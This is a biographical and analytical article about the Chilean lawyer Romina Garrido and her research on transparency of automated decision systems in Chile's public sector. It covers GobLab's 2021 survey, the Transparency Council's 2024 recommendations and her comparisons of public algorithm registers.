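# Romina Garrido, Chilean lawyer and researcher on public-sector data and AI

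## Who is Romina Garrido, and what work led to GobLab?

Romina Garrido Iglesias is a Chilean lawyer who works on personal data protection and on the algorithms public bodies use in making decisions about people. She was deputy director of GobLab, the public innovation laboratory of the School of Government at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez (UAI), a private Chilean university. In December 2023 she joined the law firm Prieto Abogados to start its data protection practice, and in 2025 she became chair of the commission that advises the government on implementing Chile's new data protection law. Since 11 March 2026 she has been undersecretary of telecommunications under President José Antonio Kast. The decree appointing her is *Nombra a Subsecretaria de Telecomunicaciones* (Diario Oficial, 2026). She was still using that title on 1 December, when she signed *La infraestructura digital no se puede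 dar por hecha* (2026), a column in the newspaper Diario Financiero.

The work on algorithms concerns computer systems that now help decide who gets priority for medical care, who gets the last free place at a public school and whom the authorities inspect, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025). People have little chance of contesting such a decision unless they know that a system was involved and what information about them it used. This was hard to find out in 2019, when requests for information about seven automated public-sector systems produced complete information for only one, according to slides by GobLab's director, María Paz Hermosilla (2026).

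### GobLab, the Transparency Council and their vocabulary

GobLab, which works on data science in the public sector, is a university body with no regulatory powers. Adolfo Ibáñez University (2025) lists it among the programmes of its School of Government. Hermosilla (2021), in *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, describes a GobLab project on ethical algorithms that began with a course for 40 officials from 33 public services. GobLab then helped public bodies write their tenders so that suppliers had to meet requirements on transparency, fairness and privacy from the start. It planned to monitor each contract and to run an ethical evaluation of the system before it was tested in the field. Two tenders went through this process, one for Fonasa, the public health insurer, and one for the public defender's office. Hermosilla's slides do not mention Garrido, so it is unclear from them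 which of these tasks, if any, were hers.

*El ABC de la Inteligencia Artificial en la Administración Pública* (Hermosilla, 2023) defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that a computer follows to do a particular task. An algorithm need not involve artificial intelligence, and can be as simple as a formula that adds up points for income and family size. An automated decision system (SDA, its Spanish acronym) is technology that assists or replaces a person's decision in a public body, whether it automates the decision fully or partly.

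Hermosilla describes two Chilean systems that automate decisions to different degrees. DART analyses eye examinations of people with diabetes and can rule out 80% of the cases without anomalies, so that scarce ophthalmologists can see more patients. The school admission system, SAE, goes further because its algorithm itself allocates places in public and subsidised schools.

Algorithmic transparency means making public which of these systems an institution uses, what for, with what data and how they work. In Chile, responsibility for this falls partly to the Transparency Council (Consejo para la Transparencia, CPLT), which oversees access to public information. In 2024 the Council issued recommendations that, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo, aim to let citizens know how officials use algorithms to make decisions and dispute those decisions. Garrido has spoken at a Council event as an outside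 expert from the university and the law firm.

Access to public information and protection of personal data are different rights, but they are easy to confuse because both concern what the state keeps in its files. The right of access lets citizens ask a ministry how it works, even if the matter does not affect them. Data protection gives people some control over information about themselves, whether a ministry or a company holds it. In school admissions, for example, the rule for allocating places is a public matter that every parent has a reason to want published, while a child's application is personal data.

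A public body can usually publish the rule and keep the applications private. Deciding what to publish is harder when a system has learned its rule from thousands of patients' records, or when an official cites privacy as a reason to release nothing. Such cases are probably not rare, because most of the systems that UAI and the Council found in a joint 2021 study used personal data, according to Hermosilla. A data protection lawyer is therefore a sensible choice for a laboratory that wants the state to publish more.

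### Training and work for the state

The fullest account of Garrido's career is Legal 500's *Romina Garrido*, an entry in an international directory of law firms. Prieto Abogados supplied the text, so it calls for the same caution as any firm's description of its own lawyer. The entry is also out of date, because it describes Garrido as chair of the Implementation Commission, which the government set up in June 2025, but does not mention the telecommunications post.

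According to the firm's profile, Garrido earned a law degree from Universidad de Valparaíso in 2008, then a diploma in information technology law in 2009 and a master's degree in law and new technologies in 2016, both from Universidad de Chile. The profile also lists an undated post at the Library of Congress and advisory work for public and private organisations since 2008, in fields including health, transport, telecommunications, scientific research and retail. The profile is the only source for the degrees and the library post, though nothing elsewhere contradicts it.

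The ministry work is better documented, by an awkward route. On 24 February 2026, after Kast had nominated Garrido, a complaint reached the Comptroller General, the office that checks the legality of what the Chilean state does. The investigative journalism centre CIPER reported on the complaint and on the contracts behind it, and El Ciudadano's *Triple Contract, Tax Debt, and Conflict of Interest* retells that report. It gives the following dates:

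- **Public Health**, 1 January 2017 to 31 December 2021. Garrido was a legal adviser on matters to do with the department that manages the health sector's information technology. This fits the law firm's account of advice on buying technology and protecting data.
- **Transport**, 2 May 2018 to 31 December 2022. Garrido supported the cabinet of the minister, Gloria Hutt, by following bills and regulations through Congress and drafting bills, reports and minutes.
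- **Telecommunications**, 9 May to 31 October 2019. This was a short contract on rules for digital television, at the agency that Garrido now heads. The firm's profile omits it.

The complainant argued that the three contracts together would have required a 17-hour working day, but that figure is poorly supported. CIPER asked the three undersecretariats how many hours each contract required. Two referred it to the formal information request procedure, and the third had not replied by the deadline. The telecommunications contract paid 450,000 pesos a month, less than a quarter of what the transport contract paid, which looks like the fee for part-time work. The complaint also places the overlap of all three contracts in December 2019, but by the article's dates the telecommunications contract had already ended. All three did overlap from May to October 2019.

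The complaint also raised a debt to the transport undersecretariat, which Garrido had reportedly repaid by then, and an alleged conflict of interest over the data protection law. CIPER tried to reach Garrido but got no answer. When the article appeared, the Comptroller had not yet decided whether to open an investigation. Garrido took office 15 days after the complaint was filed.

In or around these years, Garrido also sat on the legal advisory council of the Digital Government Division, then part of the ministry that coordinates the president's programme. Legal 500 gives no dates for the role.

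### Datos Protegidos

Before most of the ministry contracts, Garrido co-founded Datos Protegidos ("protected data"), a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for privacy. The law firm's profile mentions only Garrido as founder, but Primerus, an international network of law firms, names the lawyer Jessica Matus as co-founder and gives the year as 2015. Ten years later, Matus joined the Implementation Commission that Garrido chaired.

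Garrido and Moreno, both of Datos Protegidos, proposed a workshop for the 2017 Internet Governance Forum, the yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. The workshop was on strategic privacy litigation, which means choosing court cases for the precedent they might set, so that a win for one person changes how companies or ministries treat everyone.

Going to court made sense in Chile at the time. Law 19.628, the country's first general data protection law, dates from 1999 and created no supervisory agency to hear complaints against companies that misused personal data. A campaigner who wanted the law enforced had to go before a judge or persuade Congress to write a new one. Garrido ended up spending far more time trying to persuade Congress.

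### The post at GobLab

Garrido's time at GobLab is harder to date than the ministry contracts. One piece of evidence is *Protección de datos personales y labor estadística* (Garrido Iglesias, undated), a set of slides on the website of the United Nations economic commission for Latin America. Garrido signed the slides as deputy director. They list Cuba's 2022 data protection law and still call Chile's reform a bill, so they date from between 2022 and December 2024, when the reform became Law 21.719.

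On 15 November 2024, the Transparency Council held a seminar on algorithms in the public sector. The programme in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *¿La Inteligencia Artificial amenaza la transparencia en las instituciones?* (2024) lists Garrido as both deputy director of GobLab and director of data protection at Prieto Abogados. The panel was about what institutions had learned from trying to be transparent about their algorithms, including how they were applying the Council's new recommendations.

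Neither document gives a starting date or describes the deputy director's duties. The slides do present Garrido's own thinking as deputy director on a problem close to GobLab's. A statistics office wants large amounts of good data, and the people in the data have an interest in privacy. Garrido would let statisticians work without asking each person for consent, use sensitive data, and exchange data with other bodies that have the legal authority to hold it. In return, they would have to anonymise the data, meet stricter standards of quality and security, assess the impact on privacy before merging files from different offices, and tell people what happens to their information.

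Garrido argues from legal certainty more than from consent, which might be unexpected in a privacy campaigner. She reasons that clear rules let people trust those who hold their data, and let the holders know what they may do with it. Consent offers little protection when a ministry pays people's benefits or treats their illness, because few can refuse to give it their data. Safeguards on what officials do with the data matter more in those cases.

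Garrido has probably left her post at GobLab. *Alberto Jara and Romina Garrido seen as front-runners for Kast's Subtel*, published by the trade publication Convergencia Latina on 29 January 2026, lists her positions but does not include GobLab. The law firm's profile mentions only a course at UAI, on data protection in the public sector. Such lists can be incomplete, so the omissions are weak evidence on their own, but Garrido has also run a government department since March 2026. She most likely left between the November 2024 seminar and that appointment.

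### Private practice, teaching and the return to government

Garrido moved to Prieto Abogados while she was still at GobLab, or shortly before she started there. Legal 500's own editors write that the firm established its data protection practice in December 2023 by hiring her as counsel and head of the team. The practice later expanded to include cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

Garrido also had a consultancy, Privacy Consulting, with the lawyer Constanza Pasarin. According to El Ciudadano, its website was offering companies plans in June 2023 for complying with the data protection law, which Congress had not yet passed. Convergencia Latina still described Garrido as its founder and director in January 2026. The profile that Prieto supplied does not mention the consultancy. So for at least part of 2024, Garrido was working for a law firm, her consultancy and a university laboratory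 that advised the state, while also advising on the bill in Congress.

Besides the UAI course, Legal 500 lists Garrido's teaching on a diploma in data protection management at Universidad de Chile's economics and business faculty, a master's in medical informatics at the same university, a data protection diploma at Universidad Central and a master's in digital business at Universidad Diego Portales. Much of this teaching seems meant for managers and health professionals, who will have to apply the law without being lawyers. According to the profile, she is also a member of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, and WOMCY, an organisation for women in cybersecurity, named her one of the 50 most outstanding women in the field in Latin America in 2024.

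Kast's choice of Garrido for telecommunications surprised part of the industry. Convergencia Latina reported that people in the sector respected her knowledge of data protection but saw little connection between it and their main concern, the Spanish company Telefónica's efforts to leave a market with four mobile operators and low returns. Her work in the job has since mostly involved networks and permits. Vega (2026) reports in *Subtel hará cambios a la Ley General de Telecomunicaciones* that Garrido presented the outline of a national digital plan in October 2026, with changes to the general telecommunications law that the undersecretariat expects to send to Congress in March 2027.

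In TeleSemana's *Buscamos situar a la industria de las telecomunicaciones donde debe estar* (2026), Garrido said that other ministries lead Chile's policies on artificial intelligence and data centres, while the undersecretariat handles the connectivity that both depend on.

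## What did Garrido's research find about algorithms in the Chilean state?

People can only request information about a system if they know or suspect that it exists. Even for known systems, requests often fail to produce complete information, as happened with six of the seven in 2019, according to Hermosilla in *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*. In 2021 GobLab and the Transparency Council asked every public body under the Council's supervision which systems it was using. *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público* (Garrido, Lapostol and Hermosilla, 2021) reports the answers, examines twelve systems more closely and includes a draft rule on what public bodies should publish about them.

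Garrido wrote the study with Lapostol and Hermosilla. They did not say who wrote which part, so its arguments are theirs as much as hers. The study also shows that she was working with GobLab by October 2021, two years before she joined Prieto Abogados.

### How the survey worked

In January 2021 the Council sent an official letter to 870 bodies: 340 in central government, 442 municipal bodies, 60 health services and 28 educational institutions. It asked them to fill in a spreadsheet with each system's name and purpose, the personal data it used, the unit in charge and any information already public. The bodies had ten days to reply and got one reminder, and the researchers accepted answers until 31 March. Replies were voluntary because the Council relied on its power to cooperate with other public bodies, which is weaker than its power to issue instructions.

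The letter covered systems that take or support decisions with some autonomy, but many bodies were unsure what to report. They wrote back to ask about planning software, open data portals and the online payment of fines, and whether only systems with personal data counted.

The researchers then removed systems that only stored, transmitted or displayed information, along with payment and administrative tools. They kept a system if it suggested a course of action to an official, for example by ranking requests or recommending a rejection. When a description was too vague to classify, they searched for manuals and technical documents, and dropped the system only if they found no public information about it.

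They did not apply these criteria very evenly. They removed tools for managing employees but kept several biometric clocks that record when staff arrive at work. The final list also includes a machine in the municipality of Pinto that takes visitors' temperature and dispenses hand gel. These devices do much simpler tasks than deciding who gets a subsidy.

### The numbers, and how later sources use them

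| Stage of the survey | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies asked | 870 | |
| Valid replies | 285 | 33% of bodies asked |
| Bodies declaring at least one system | 54 | 19% of valid replies |
| Systems declared | 219 | |
| Entries left after the cleaning | 92 | 42% of systems declared |
| Different systems among them | about 77 | 35% of systems declared |

The study's text and annex both give 92 systems, but its percentages only work with 93. The study also reports removing 59.4% of the declared systems and keeping 42.5%, which adds up to more than 100%. These inconsistencies don't change the findings much, but they explain why later sources sometimes differ by a point.

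Fifty-four public bodies told the researchers they had systems. The researchers then removed more than half of the declared systems, which left 92 entries from about 40 bodies. Some of these entries repeat the same system. Five bodies declared DART, the eye examination system, and three municipalities declared the school admission algorithm, which the education ministry runs. *Informe nacional de Chile*, by Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, gives the study's result as 92 systems in 54 institutions, which combines the number of entries after the removal with the number of bodies before it.

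Hermosilla says 78% of the systems used personal data. The study's figure is 77.4%, with 18.3% not using personal data and no answer for the other 4.3%. The two percentages probably have different denominators, since 72 out of 92 systems is 78% and 72 out of 93 is 77.4%.

Her other figure, that 80% of the systems had no information on the institution's website, is 80.6% in the study. The researchers looked for a page on the institution's own site that disclosed the system and its purpose. They did not count tender documents on the state's procurement portal, press reports or a supplier's website, so a system in the 80% was not necessarily secret. But they had already removed doubtful systems that left no public trace when they cleaned the data, which may have made the state look slightly more open than it was.

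Relying on what institutions declare is a more serious problem. Two-thirds of the bodies did not answer, and 231 of the 285 that did said they had no such systems. The researchers checked each denial with a standard web search and in 14 cases found public evidence of a system, sometimes on the institution's own pages. GobLab sent the evidence to all 14 and invited them to correct their answers, but none replied. Some bodies with intelligence functions admitted using automated systems but refused to identify them.

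So the 92 entries are a minimum, covering only what officials were able and willing to name in early 2021. They can't be reliably scaled up to all 870 bodies, because those that didn't answer may be quite different from those that did. The 14 bodies' denials seem at least as important as the count, because a citizen who asked one of them about its algorithms might have received the same wrong answer.

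### What the systems decide

Health accounted for 37% of the systems, compared with 13% for economic affairs, 12% for public order and security, 11% for housing and 10% for social protection. About three-quarters were used for a public body's main work, and the rest for internal functions such as personnel.

The health insurer Fonasa reported using a neural network to check medical leave certificates, with the aim of paying people sooner. The network lets through certificates that look correctly issued and sends any with an anomaly to a doctor for review. It does not reject claims, but those sent for review take longer.

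Sercotec, an agency that supports small businesses, used a much simpler program for its Reactívate grant scheme. The program read applicants' sales from their tax forms and disqualified those whose sales were above the limit or who had not declared value-added tax. It scored applicants on how far their sales had fallen and ranked them by points, and the ranking was used to set the cut-off. None of this requires machine learning, but an error in reading one form could still cause a shop to lose its grant.

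The prison service declared several systems with higher stakes. One estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Another proposes conduct grades every two months, based on education, work and the prisoner's intervention plan. A third calculates how long a former prisoner must keep signing in before applying to have a criminal record erased.

The Transparency Council declared two systems of its own. People can use one to check, before filing a complaint about refused information, whether it looks admissible. The other calculates the variable pay of the Council's legal analysts.

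### How much could an outsider find out?

For the second part of the study, the authors chose twelve systems and looked for answers to thirteen questions about each, taken from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The questions cover a system's legal basis, data, purpose, logic and cost, who built it and who runs it, which groups it affects and how the agency monitors it. The authors preferred this list to European data protection law because that law covers only personal data.

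The researchers found answers to twelve of the thirteen questions for the best-documented system and to four for the worst, with an average of 8.5. They had only considered systems with some published information, and they accepted answers from suppliers' websites and from public bodies' replies to the survey. The material was scattered across sites written for different readers and took considerable work to put together, so a parent or patient would probably find much less than the research team did.

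The exercise weakened a common argument for secrecy, because the researchers found general explanations of how systems worked that did not infringe anyone's intellectual property. Public bodies had written most of this information themselves, so many agencies could already explain their systems.

### The legal argument

In 2021 Chile had no specific rule on the transparency of automated decision systems. France had a law requiring agencies to publish a list of algorithms used in decisions that affect citizens, Canada had a binding federal directive, and New Zealand had a voluntary charter. Garrido and colleagues argued that Chile could achieve most of this transparency without a new law.

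They start by classifying an algorithm legally as a form of intangible property. Private law applies when a private company uses one in dealing with its customers, but once a ministry uses it to carry out public functions, administrative law applies to both the ministry and the system.

Law 20.285, Chile's law on access to public information, covered the state's algorithms only in part. It requires public bodies to publish certain information proactively, such as their powers and contracts, and lets people request the rest. In practice, both duties had come to center on documents. A citizen might find the contract for a piece of software and the resolution refusing a housing subsidy without learning that the software had ranked the applicants.

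However, the principle behind the law is broader than that practice and covers both the reasons for an official decision and the procedure that led to it. If a program scores the applicants, the scoring is part of both. Law 19.628 adds that people should know why an institution is processing their personal data, but this doesn't apply to systems that use no such data, like the frost forecasts and pest alerts on the study's list.

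On this view, the information is already public in principle, but agencies lack an instruction telling them what to publish and where. Law 20.285 lets the Transparency Council issue general instructions, but only to the bodies it directly supervises.

This last step looks the weakest. An agency could object that the Council would be creating a new duty, which is a job for Congress. The paper answers this objection by tying its criteria to existing duties. That works well for an agency's legal powers, spending and use of personal data, but for a system's logic, probably the most contested item, the paper relies mostly on the general principle of transparency.

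### "Meaningful" transparency and the proposed rule

Garrido and her co-authors borrow the idea of meaningful transparency from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which means giving the public the information and tools they need to evaluate these systems and deal with them. Transparency in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Published source code could be accurate but useless to someone who has just lost a school place, while a short explanation that helps that person might not satisfy an engineer.

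The authors want agencies to publish the information before anyone asks for it and before the system has dealt with the person concerned. An agency could not withhold relevant information because a system is too complicated or because its own staff do not understand it. If a supplier has the knowledge, the agency remains responsible to citizens and should make sharing it a condition of the purchase.

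From this they derive seven criteria for a standard: legal powers and policy, effects and operation, purpose, data, ways to appeal, cost and construction, and contact details. The draft rule in the study's first annex turns them into eight items that each body would publish online and keep up to date:

1. the system's name;
2. the legal powers that allow the body to use it;
3. the policy, plan or programme it serves;
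4. the logic of its decisions and their effects, in text, graphics, video or another suitable form;
5. the categories of data it uses, and for what purpose;
6. how to challenge a decision, including the legal basis, the deadline and where to file;
7. what it cost, and whether an outside company helped to build it;
8. contact details for the unit in charge.

The draft is most detailed on appeals. Its reasoning is that a system's output becomes part of an official decision, so any appeal available against the decision also covers the output. People therefore do not need a new right to contest an algorithm, but they do need to know that one was involved and how long they have to complain.

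The draft covers less than the thirteen questions the authors had asked about the twelve systems. It does not require an agency to say which alternatives it considered, how it reduces risks or how it monitors results, so a citizen could learn how a system works without learning how often it goes wrong. The authors call their proposal conservative, and they deliberately left bias, privacy and accountability out of the study. The draft leaves the name of the legal instrument blank, so it does not settle whether the rule would be binding, and in 2024 the Council chose to issue recommendations.

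### The 2023 conference paper

The same three authors returned to the subject in *Algorithmic Transparency from the South* (Lapostol Piderit, Garrido Iglesias and Hermosilla Cornejo, 2023), which examines how transparent the algorithms in Chile's public administration are. They presented the paper in Chicago at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

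*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of research on explainable AI, briefly summarizes Chilean work that fits this paper. The summary describes a systematic evaluation of government systems against a transparency framework, with an emphasis on the public being able to find and understand information about them. That is close to the method of the twelve-system analysis, so the paper seems to continue that part of the 2021 study more than the survey of 870 bodies. The paper also presented the Chilean case in English to an international research audience.

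### From 92 systems to 117

Because surveys go out of date, GobLab also maintains a public algorithms repository, which it started in 2021. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) assessed this repository, which Garrido's own laboratory runs, and counted 101 systems in it. They describe its scope as wide but its depth as limited, with 12 or 13 facts about each system on the website and 19 in the downloadable file.

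*Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud* (Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana, 2025) reports that GobLab chooses the entries using its own method and that a committee from several disciplines meets monthly to supervise the selection. The repository separates systems that give officials information or analysis from those that make decisions themselves.

The most recent count is 117 systems, for 2024. Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina take this figure from a 2025 GobLab report, and Radio Nuevo Mundo gives the same number. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana write that the annual report published in March 2025 counted 127 systems, 29 of them in health. The 127 appears to be a mistake, because the report's funding percentages convert into whole numbers of systems with a total of 117 but not 127.

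It is still hard to find out what the systems cost, which is one of the items in the 2021 draft rule. GobLab had funding information for 51 of the 117 systems and none for 43. Public bodies had developed the other 23 themselves, and it was unclear whether those systems had their own budgets.

Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina write that the number of catalogued systems rose from 50 to 117 between 2021 and 2025, and conclude that their use is constantly expanding. That is probably true, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The survey missed every system in the bodies that did not answer, and at least 14 bodies denied using systems that had left public traces. Each time GobLab finds one of these older systems, the count goes up even though nothing in the government has changed. We would need a start date for each system to tell new systems from newly found ones. It is also not safe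 to compare the survey's 92 with the repository's 117, because the 92 include the same system several times.

The count can also be too high. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana investigated one catalogued algorithm, which the health ministry had announced in 2019 to prioritise patients on waiting lists. In reply to an information request in 2023, the ministry's undersecretariat for healthcare networks said the work had been exploratory and did not bind any hospital. The researchers concluded that no such algorithm was in operation.

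The count also depends on the definition used. According to Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, the UN's economic commission for Latin America counted only 45 systems in Chile's public sector in its regional survey, but it was looking for artificial intelligence, while GobLab also includes simple programs that add up points.

More recent evidence suggests that many systems have yet to be found. For its *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), the Transparency Council sent information requests to 18 central government bodies, and nine replied that they were using automated decision systems. The Council's description of how it chose the 18 contains a typing error, but it appears to say that a review of documents had found no such systems in any of them. If so, the review missed systems at half of these bodies.

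## How did the research become guidance for public bodies?

Garrido and colleagues attached a draft rule to their 2021 study but left the name of the legal instrument blank. GobLab and the Transparency Council then spent about two years preparing a general instruction that would have been binding on public bodies, but in August 2024 the Council issued voluntary recommendations instead.

### The draft instruction and the pilot

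According to Hermosilla, the project team wrote a preliminary proposal in March and April 2022, held working groups in May and June, and drafted the instruction in July and August. It tested the draft in public bodies from August to October, worked on a final version until April 2023, and planned a public consultation for October and November 2023. The Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory funded the work as part of a larger GobLab project on ethical algorithms.

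The partners described their plan in *Chile's road to algorithmic transparency*, a 2023 guest post for the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. The planned instruction would have required more than a thousand agencies to report the algorithms they used to serve the public. Each agency would have had to identify its systems and their suppliers, list the services that used the systems, and explain how the systems worked, including whether they used personal data or sorted people into categories.

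The pilot covered seven algorithms in four public bodies, according to Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*. Officials tried to collect and publish the information, and users then judged whether it was useful and easy to find. The partners wrote that officials had run into difficulties and said they had adjusted the draft, but they didn't specify which items caused trouble or what they changed. The trial was also very small for a rule meant to bind more than a thousand bodies.

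### Why the Council chose a recommendation

The Council's board unanimously approved the text on 1 August 2024, and the Council published it in the official gazette on 30 August (Consejo para la Transparencia, 2024). The text kept the three-part structure of the planned general instruction, which would have bound every body subject to the transparency law. But it was issued as a recommendation, so it describes good practice that each body can adopt or ignore.

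The older duties to publish contracts and answer information requests still apply. In its guide to the recommendations, the Consejo para la Transparencia gives the example of Laura Eniax, a virtual assistant that manages waiting lists at the Hospital del Salvador. The hospital's transparency site already links to the tender through which it bought the system.

Arriagada and Garrido write that the Council discussed at length whether compliance should be mandatory before it settled on recommendations, but they don't give its reasons. Natalia González, a later president of the Council, defended the choice in an October 2025 column for Radio Nuevo Mundo. She argued that a recommendation lets the Council see how quickly public bodies adopt it and what gets in their way. Municipalities have less capacity than ministries, and she warned that very rigid rules could turn into declarations that nobody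 can fulfil.

That may not have been the board's reasoning in 2024, when Bernardo Navarrete was president. It may also have worried that a duty to explain a system's logic needed an act of Congress, the weak point in the 2021 legal argument, but this is a guess.

Garrido welcomed the result in a Council press release carried by Mediabanco (2024), calling it the product of two years of joint work and a significant advance in regulating public sector algorithms. She took the wide participation as a sign of broad agreement that transparency was needed. She didn't mention that the text was voluntary, but a congratulatory quote in a partner's press release is weak evidence of what she thought about losing the binding version.

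Garrido was due to speak on a panel at the Council's conference that November. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT lidera encuentro internacional sobre transparencia algorítmica e inteligencia artificial* (2024) outlines the panel and puts the audience at more than 300, in person and online, but doesn't report anything she said.

### What the Council asks public bodies to publish

The Council issued its guide in mid-2025. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia lanza guía para fortalecer la transparencia* (2025) reports that the Council wants public bodies to adopt the recommendations gradually, according to their technical maturity. They can start with a few systems and add others later.

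A public body should publish information about any automated decision system that affects people's fundamental rights or their access to services and benefits, including systems that help select whom to inspect or penalise. It can leave out purely internal systems and those still in a test or pilot phase. The exception for tests and pilots could matter a good deal, because a pilot may involve real patients or applicants.

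The information belongs in a section called "Transparencia algorítmica" on the body's transparency website, and the Council suggests monthly updates. A body that uses the state's shared transparency portal first has to email the Council to ask it to turn on the section.

The school admission system, SAE, is one of the guide's examples. The table fills in the Council's form for SAE from the guide's description where possible, and the education ministry would have to supply the rest.

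| Part of the form | Item | Entry for the school admission system |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name and internal identifier | Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE); identifier from the ministry |
| System | Version and date | From the ministry |
| System | Questions and complaints | A link to a special channel, or a statement that the general rules apply; whether a special channel lets families object to an automated decision |
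| System | Owner and supplier | State property or private licence, with the supplier's name if private |
| System | Further information | A link |
| Service | Name and description | Admission to public and subsidised schools |
| Service | Unit using the system | From the ministry |
| Service | Further information | A link, if there is one |
| Service | Legal act behind the service | Type, title, number, date and link |
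| Specifications | Purpose | To reduce social segregation, end arbitrary discrimination and shorten the wait for enrolment |
| Specifications | How it works | It orders applicants at random, taking priority criteria into account |
| Specifications | Ranking or profiling | Yes; the ministry lists the priority groups, why they matter and how they affect the order |
| Specifications | Consequences of using personal data | The data affect which school offers a child a place |
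| Specifications | Reasons for a negative decision | Probably too few places and too low a position in the order |
| Specifications | Type of model | An allocation algorithm |
| Specifications | Personal data | Yes; the ministry lists the categories and states whether any are sensitive |
| Specifications | Impact assessments | Links to any on data protection or human rights, with the risks and the response to them |
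| Specifications | Training and test data | Probably no training data, if people wrote the rules |
| Specifications | Privacy policy | A link |

The Council's form covers impact assessments, training data and the factors that lead to a refusal, none of which were in the 2021 draft rule. But the form has no field for cost, which the draft included, or for how often a system makes mistakes.

The recommendations also call for less detail on appeals than the draft, which required information such as the deadline. A public body can answer that its general complaint rules apply, and the Council says bodies need not create a special procedure.

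### Does this help the people affected?

A parent who read such an entry would learn that the result depended partly on chance and partly on priorities, such as having a sibling at the school. The entry wouldn't show where their own child came in the random order or whether the system had correctly registered the sibling, which are probably the things a disappointed parent most wants to know.

Arriagada and Garrido acknowledge that people can learn from public registers that an algorithm is in use, but usually not how it worked in their case. When a system makes decisions that affect people's rights or access to services, they recommend also giving the person concerned an automatic explanation.

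In an interview for Arriagada and Garrido, a member of the GobLab repository team defended providing general information, arguing that someone who knows a system exists can request more details under the transparency law or challenge the decision. This seems right, but it mostly helps people with the time and confidence to do either.

The Consejo para la Transparencia does not accept technical complexity as a reason to withhold information. If nobody can explain a system's output, the public body using it should say so and publish what it does know. But the body may still have grounds for secrecy if disclosure would harm inspections, cybersecurity, personal data or a supplier's intellectual property.

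The Consejo para la Transparencia cites two of its own decisions in the guide. In one, it rejected a complaint against the tax service for refusing to reveal the parameters the service used to judge which taxpayers were more likely to break the rules. The other concerned Alerta Niñez, a score that identifies children at higher risk of having their rights violated. The Council upheld part of the complaint but kept the targeting instrument secret.

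The recommendations nevertheless include systems that assess risks to children among those suitable for publication. The two positions are compatible if the ministry publishes the purpose of the score and the kinds of data it uses, but not the instrument itself. Arriagada and Garrido suggest a similar compromise for audit agencies, which could tell people that an automated process is involved without revealing how to evade it.

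### GobLab's tools

GobLab had meanwhile been building tools to help officials document and check their systems. It presented two of them in June 2024 to about a hundred people working on public innovation, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*. Chile's national research agency funded the two tools, and GobLab invited public bodies to try them.

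The first is an algorithmic transparency sheet, which works for any kind of data science or AI model. Officials answer 44 questions in nine sections, and the tool produces a PDF that they can publish or keep as internal documentation, as Hermosilla explains. The Council's recommendations let public bodies link to such sheets, so officials could reuse much of the work.

The second measures statistical bias and fairness to help officials find out whether a model disadvantages some groups. Indice Latam reports that it could be useful for auditing systems already in use as well as testing new ones. It goes beyond the Council's form, since a body could complete every field about a system's logic and data without checking whether the system made more mistakes for women than for men.

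By February 2026 GobLab also had an algorithmic impact assessment for identifying risks before they cause harm. A project running until November 2027 will extend the platform's tools, focusing on generative AI. Hermosilla doesn't credit the tools to any individual, so there is no good basis for attributing them to Garrido.

### Lessons from the EU and the UK

Garrido's views are easier to trace in two reports from November 2024 that she wrote with Arturo Arriagada, also of UAI, for the Global Partnership on AI. This international initiative merged its work with the OECD's that year. The reports don't represent the positions of the initiative's member governments.

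For the first, Arriagada and Garrido chose three public registers of algorithms from a list of 83, selecting ones that differed in location, type of operator and way of collecting information. They interviewed one person who ran each register and six people who contributed to or used the registers, and spent a month examining each website.

| | Chile | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
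| Operator | University laboratory | European Commission | National government |
| Systems listed | 101 | 1,666 | 9 |
| Facts about each | Up to 19 | 46 | 37 to 72 |
| Main source of information | Published documents and news | Published sources, submissions and some interviews | The agency using the tool |
| Main purpose | Promoting data use in government, and transparency | Spreading innovation | Transparency |

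The differences in breadth and depth are largely due to who does the work. GobLab found information requests expensive and often unanswered, so it relied mostly on what was already public. Volunteers chose the entries, and research assistants, who usually stayed three to six months, gathered the facts. Their methods varied, and the team later had to correct entries that wrongly labelled systems as artificial intelligence.

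In the UK, the agency that uses a tool completes a detailed form. This can take weeks or months because several teams have to contribute and senior officials must approve the text. The Commission's register is much larger, but its staff said algorithmic transparency wasn't one of its goals. One researcher who used the register discovered during fieldwork that a listed Italian system had never got beyond a pilot.

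None of the three registers publishes source code or records whether a person controls the system. Their users are mostly officials and researchers. The British team responded that people like to know the information is available, even if they never read it, because experts can examine it for them. That only works if experts do examine it, and the team had no data on who was using the register.

In the second report, Arriagada and Garrido use these findings to recommend a public register when an algorithm has a continuous, direct effect on people, as in health or education. Responding to individual requests may be enough for a system with limited effects. Court orders are a last resort because they are slow and expensive.

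Governments starting a register should first agree on a minimum set of facts, so that readers can compare systems. They should also decide who the main readers are, since an entry written for engineers may be useless to someone claiming a benefit. They need to involve lawyers from the start, because rules on privacy, procurement and access to information affect what an agency can publish.

For existing registers, the advice is to schedule regular updates, use plain language and measure results. Several of the suggested measures count visits, downloads or registered algorithms. These would show whether people used the register, but not whether anyone understood a decision or managed to correct one.

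### Has voluntary publication worked?

Arriagada and Garrido give several reasons why governments register so few systems, including the lack of legal duties and penalties, intellectual property, cybersecurity and fear of a public backlash. In an earlier count, the United States had 37 of the 75 active registers, which they attribute to a 2020 presidential order requiring federal agencies to list their uses of AI.

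The same research shows that mandatory disclosure has limits. The American registers vary widely in what they describe, and the UK had published only nine records, although its disclosure requirement was still recent. Arriagada and Garrido advise governments to work out whether they need new administrative rules, rather than telling them all to legislate, and suggest incentives such as grants and transparency seals. They call Chile's recommendations a first step with "positive signals", but note that each institution can choose not to publish.

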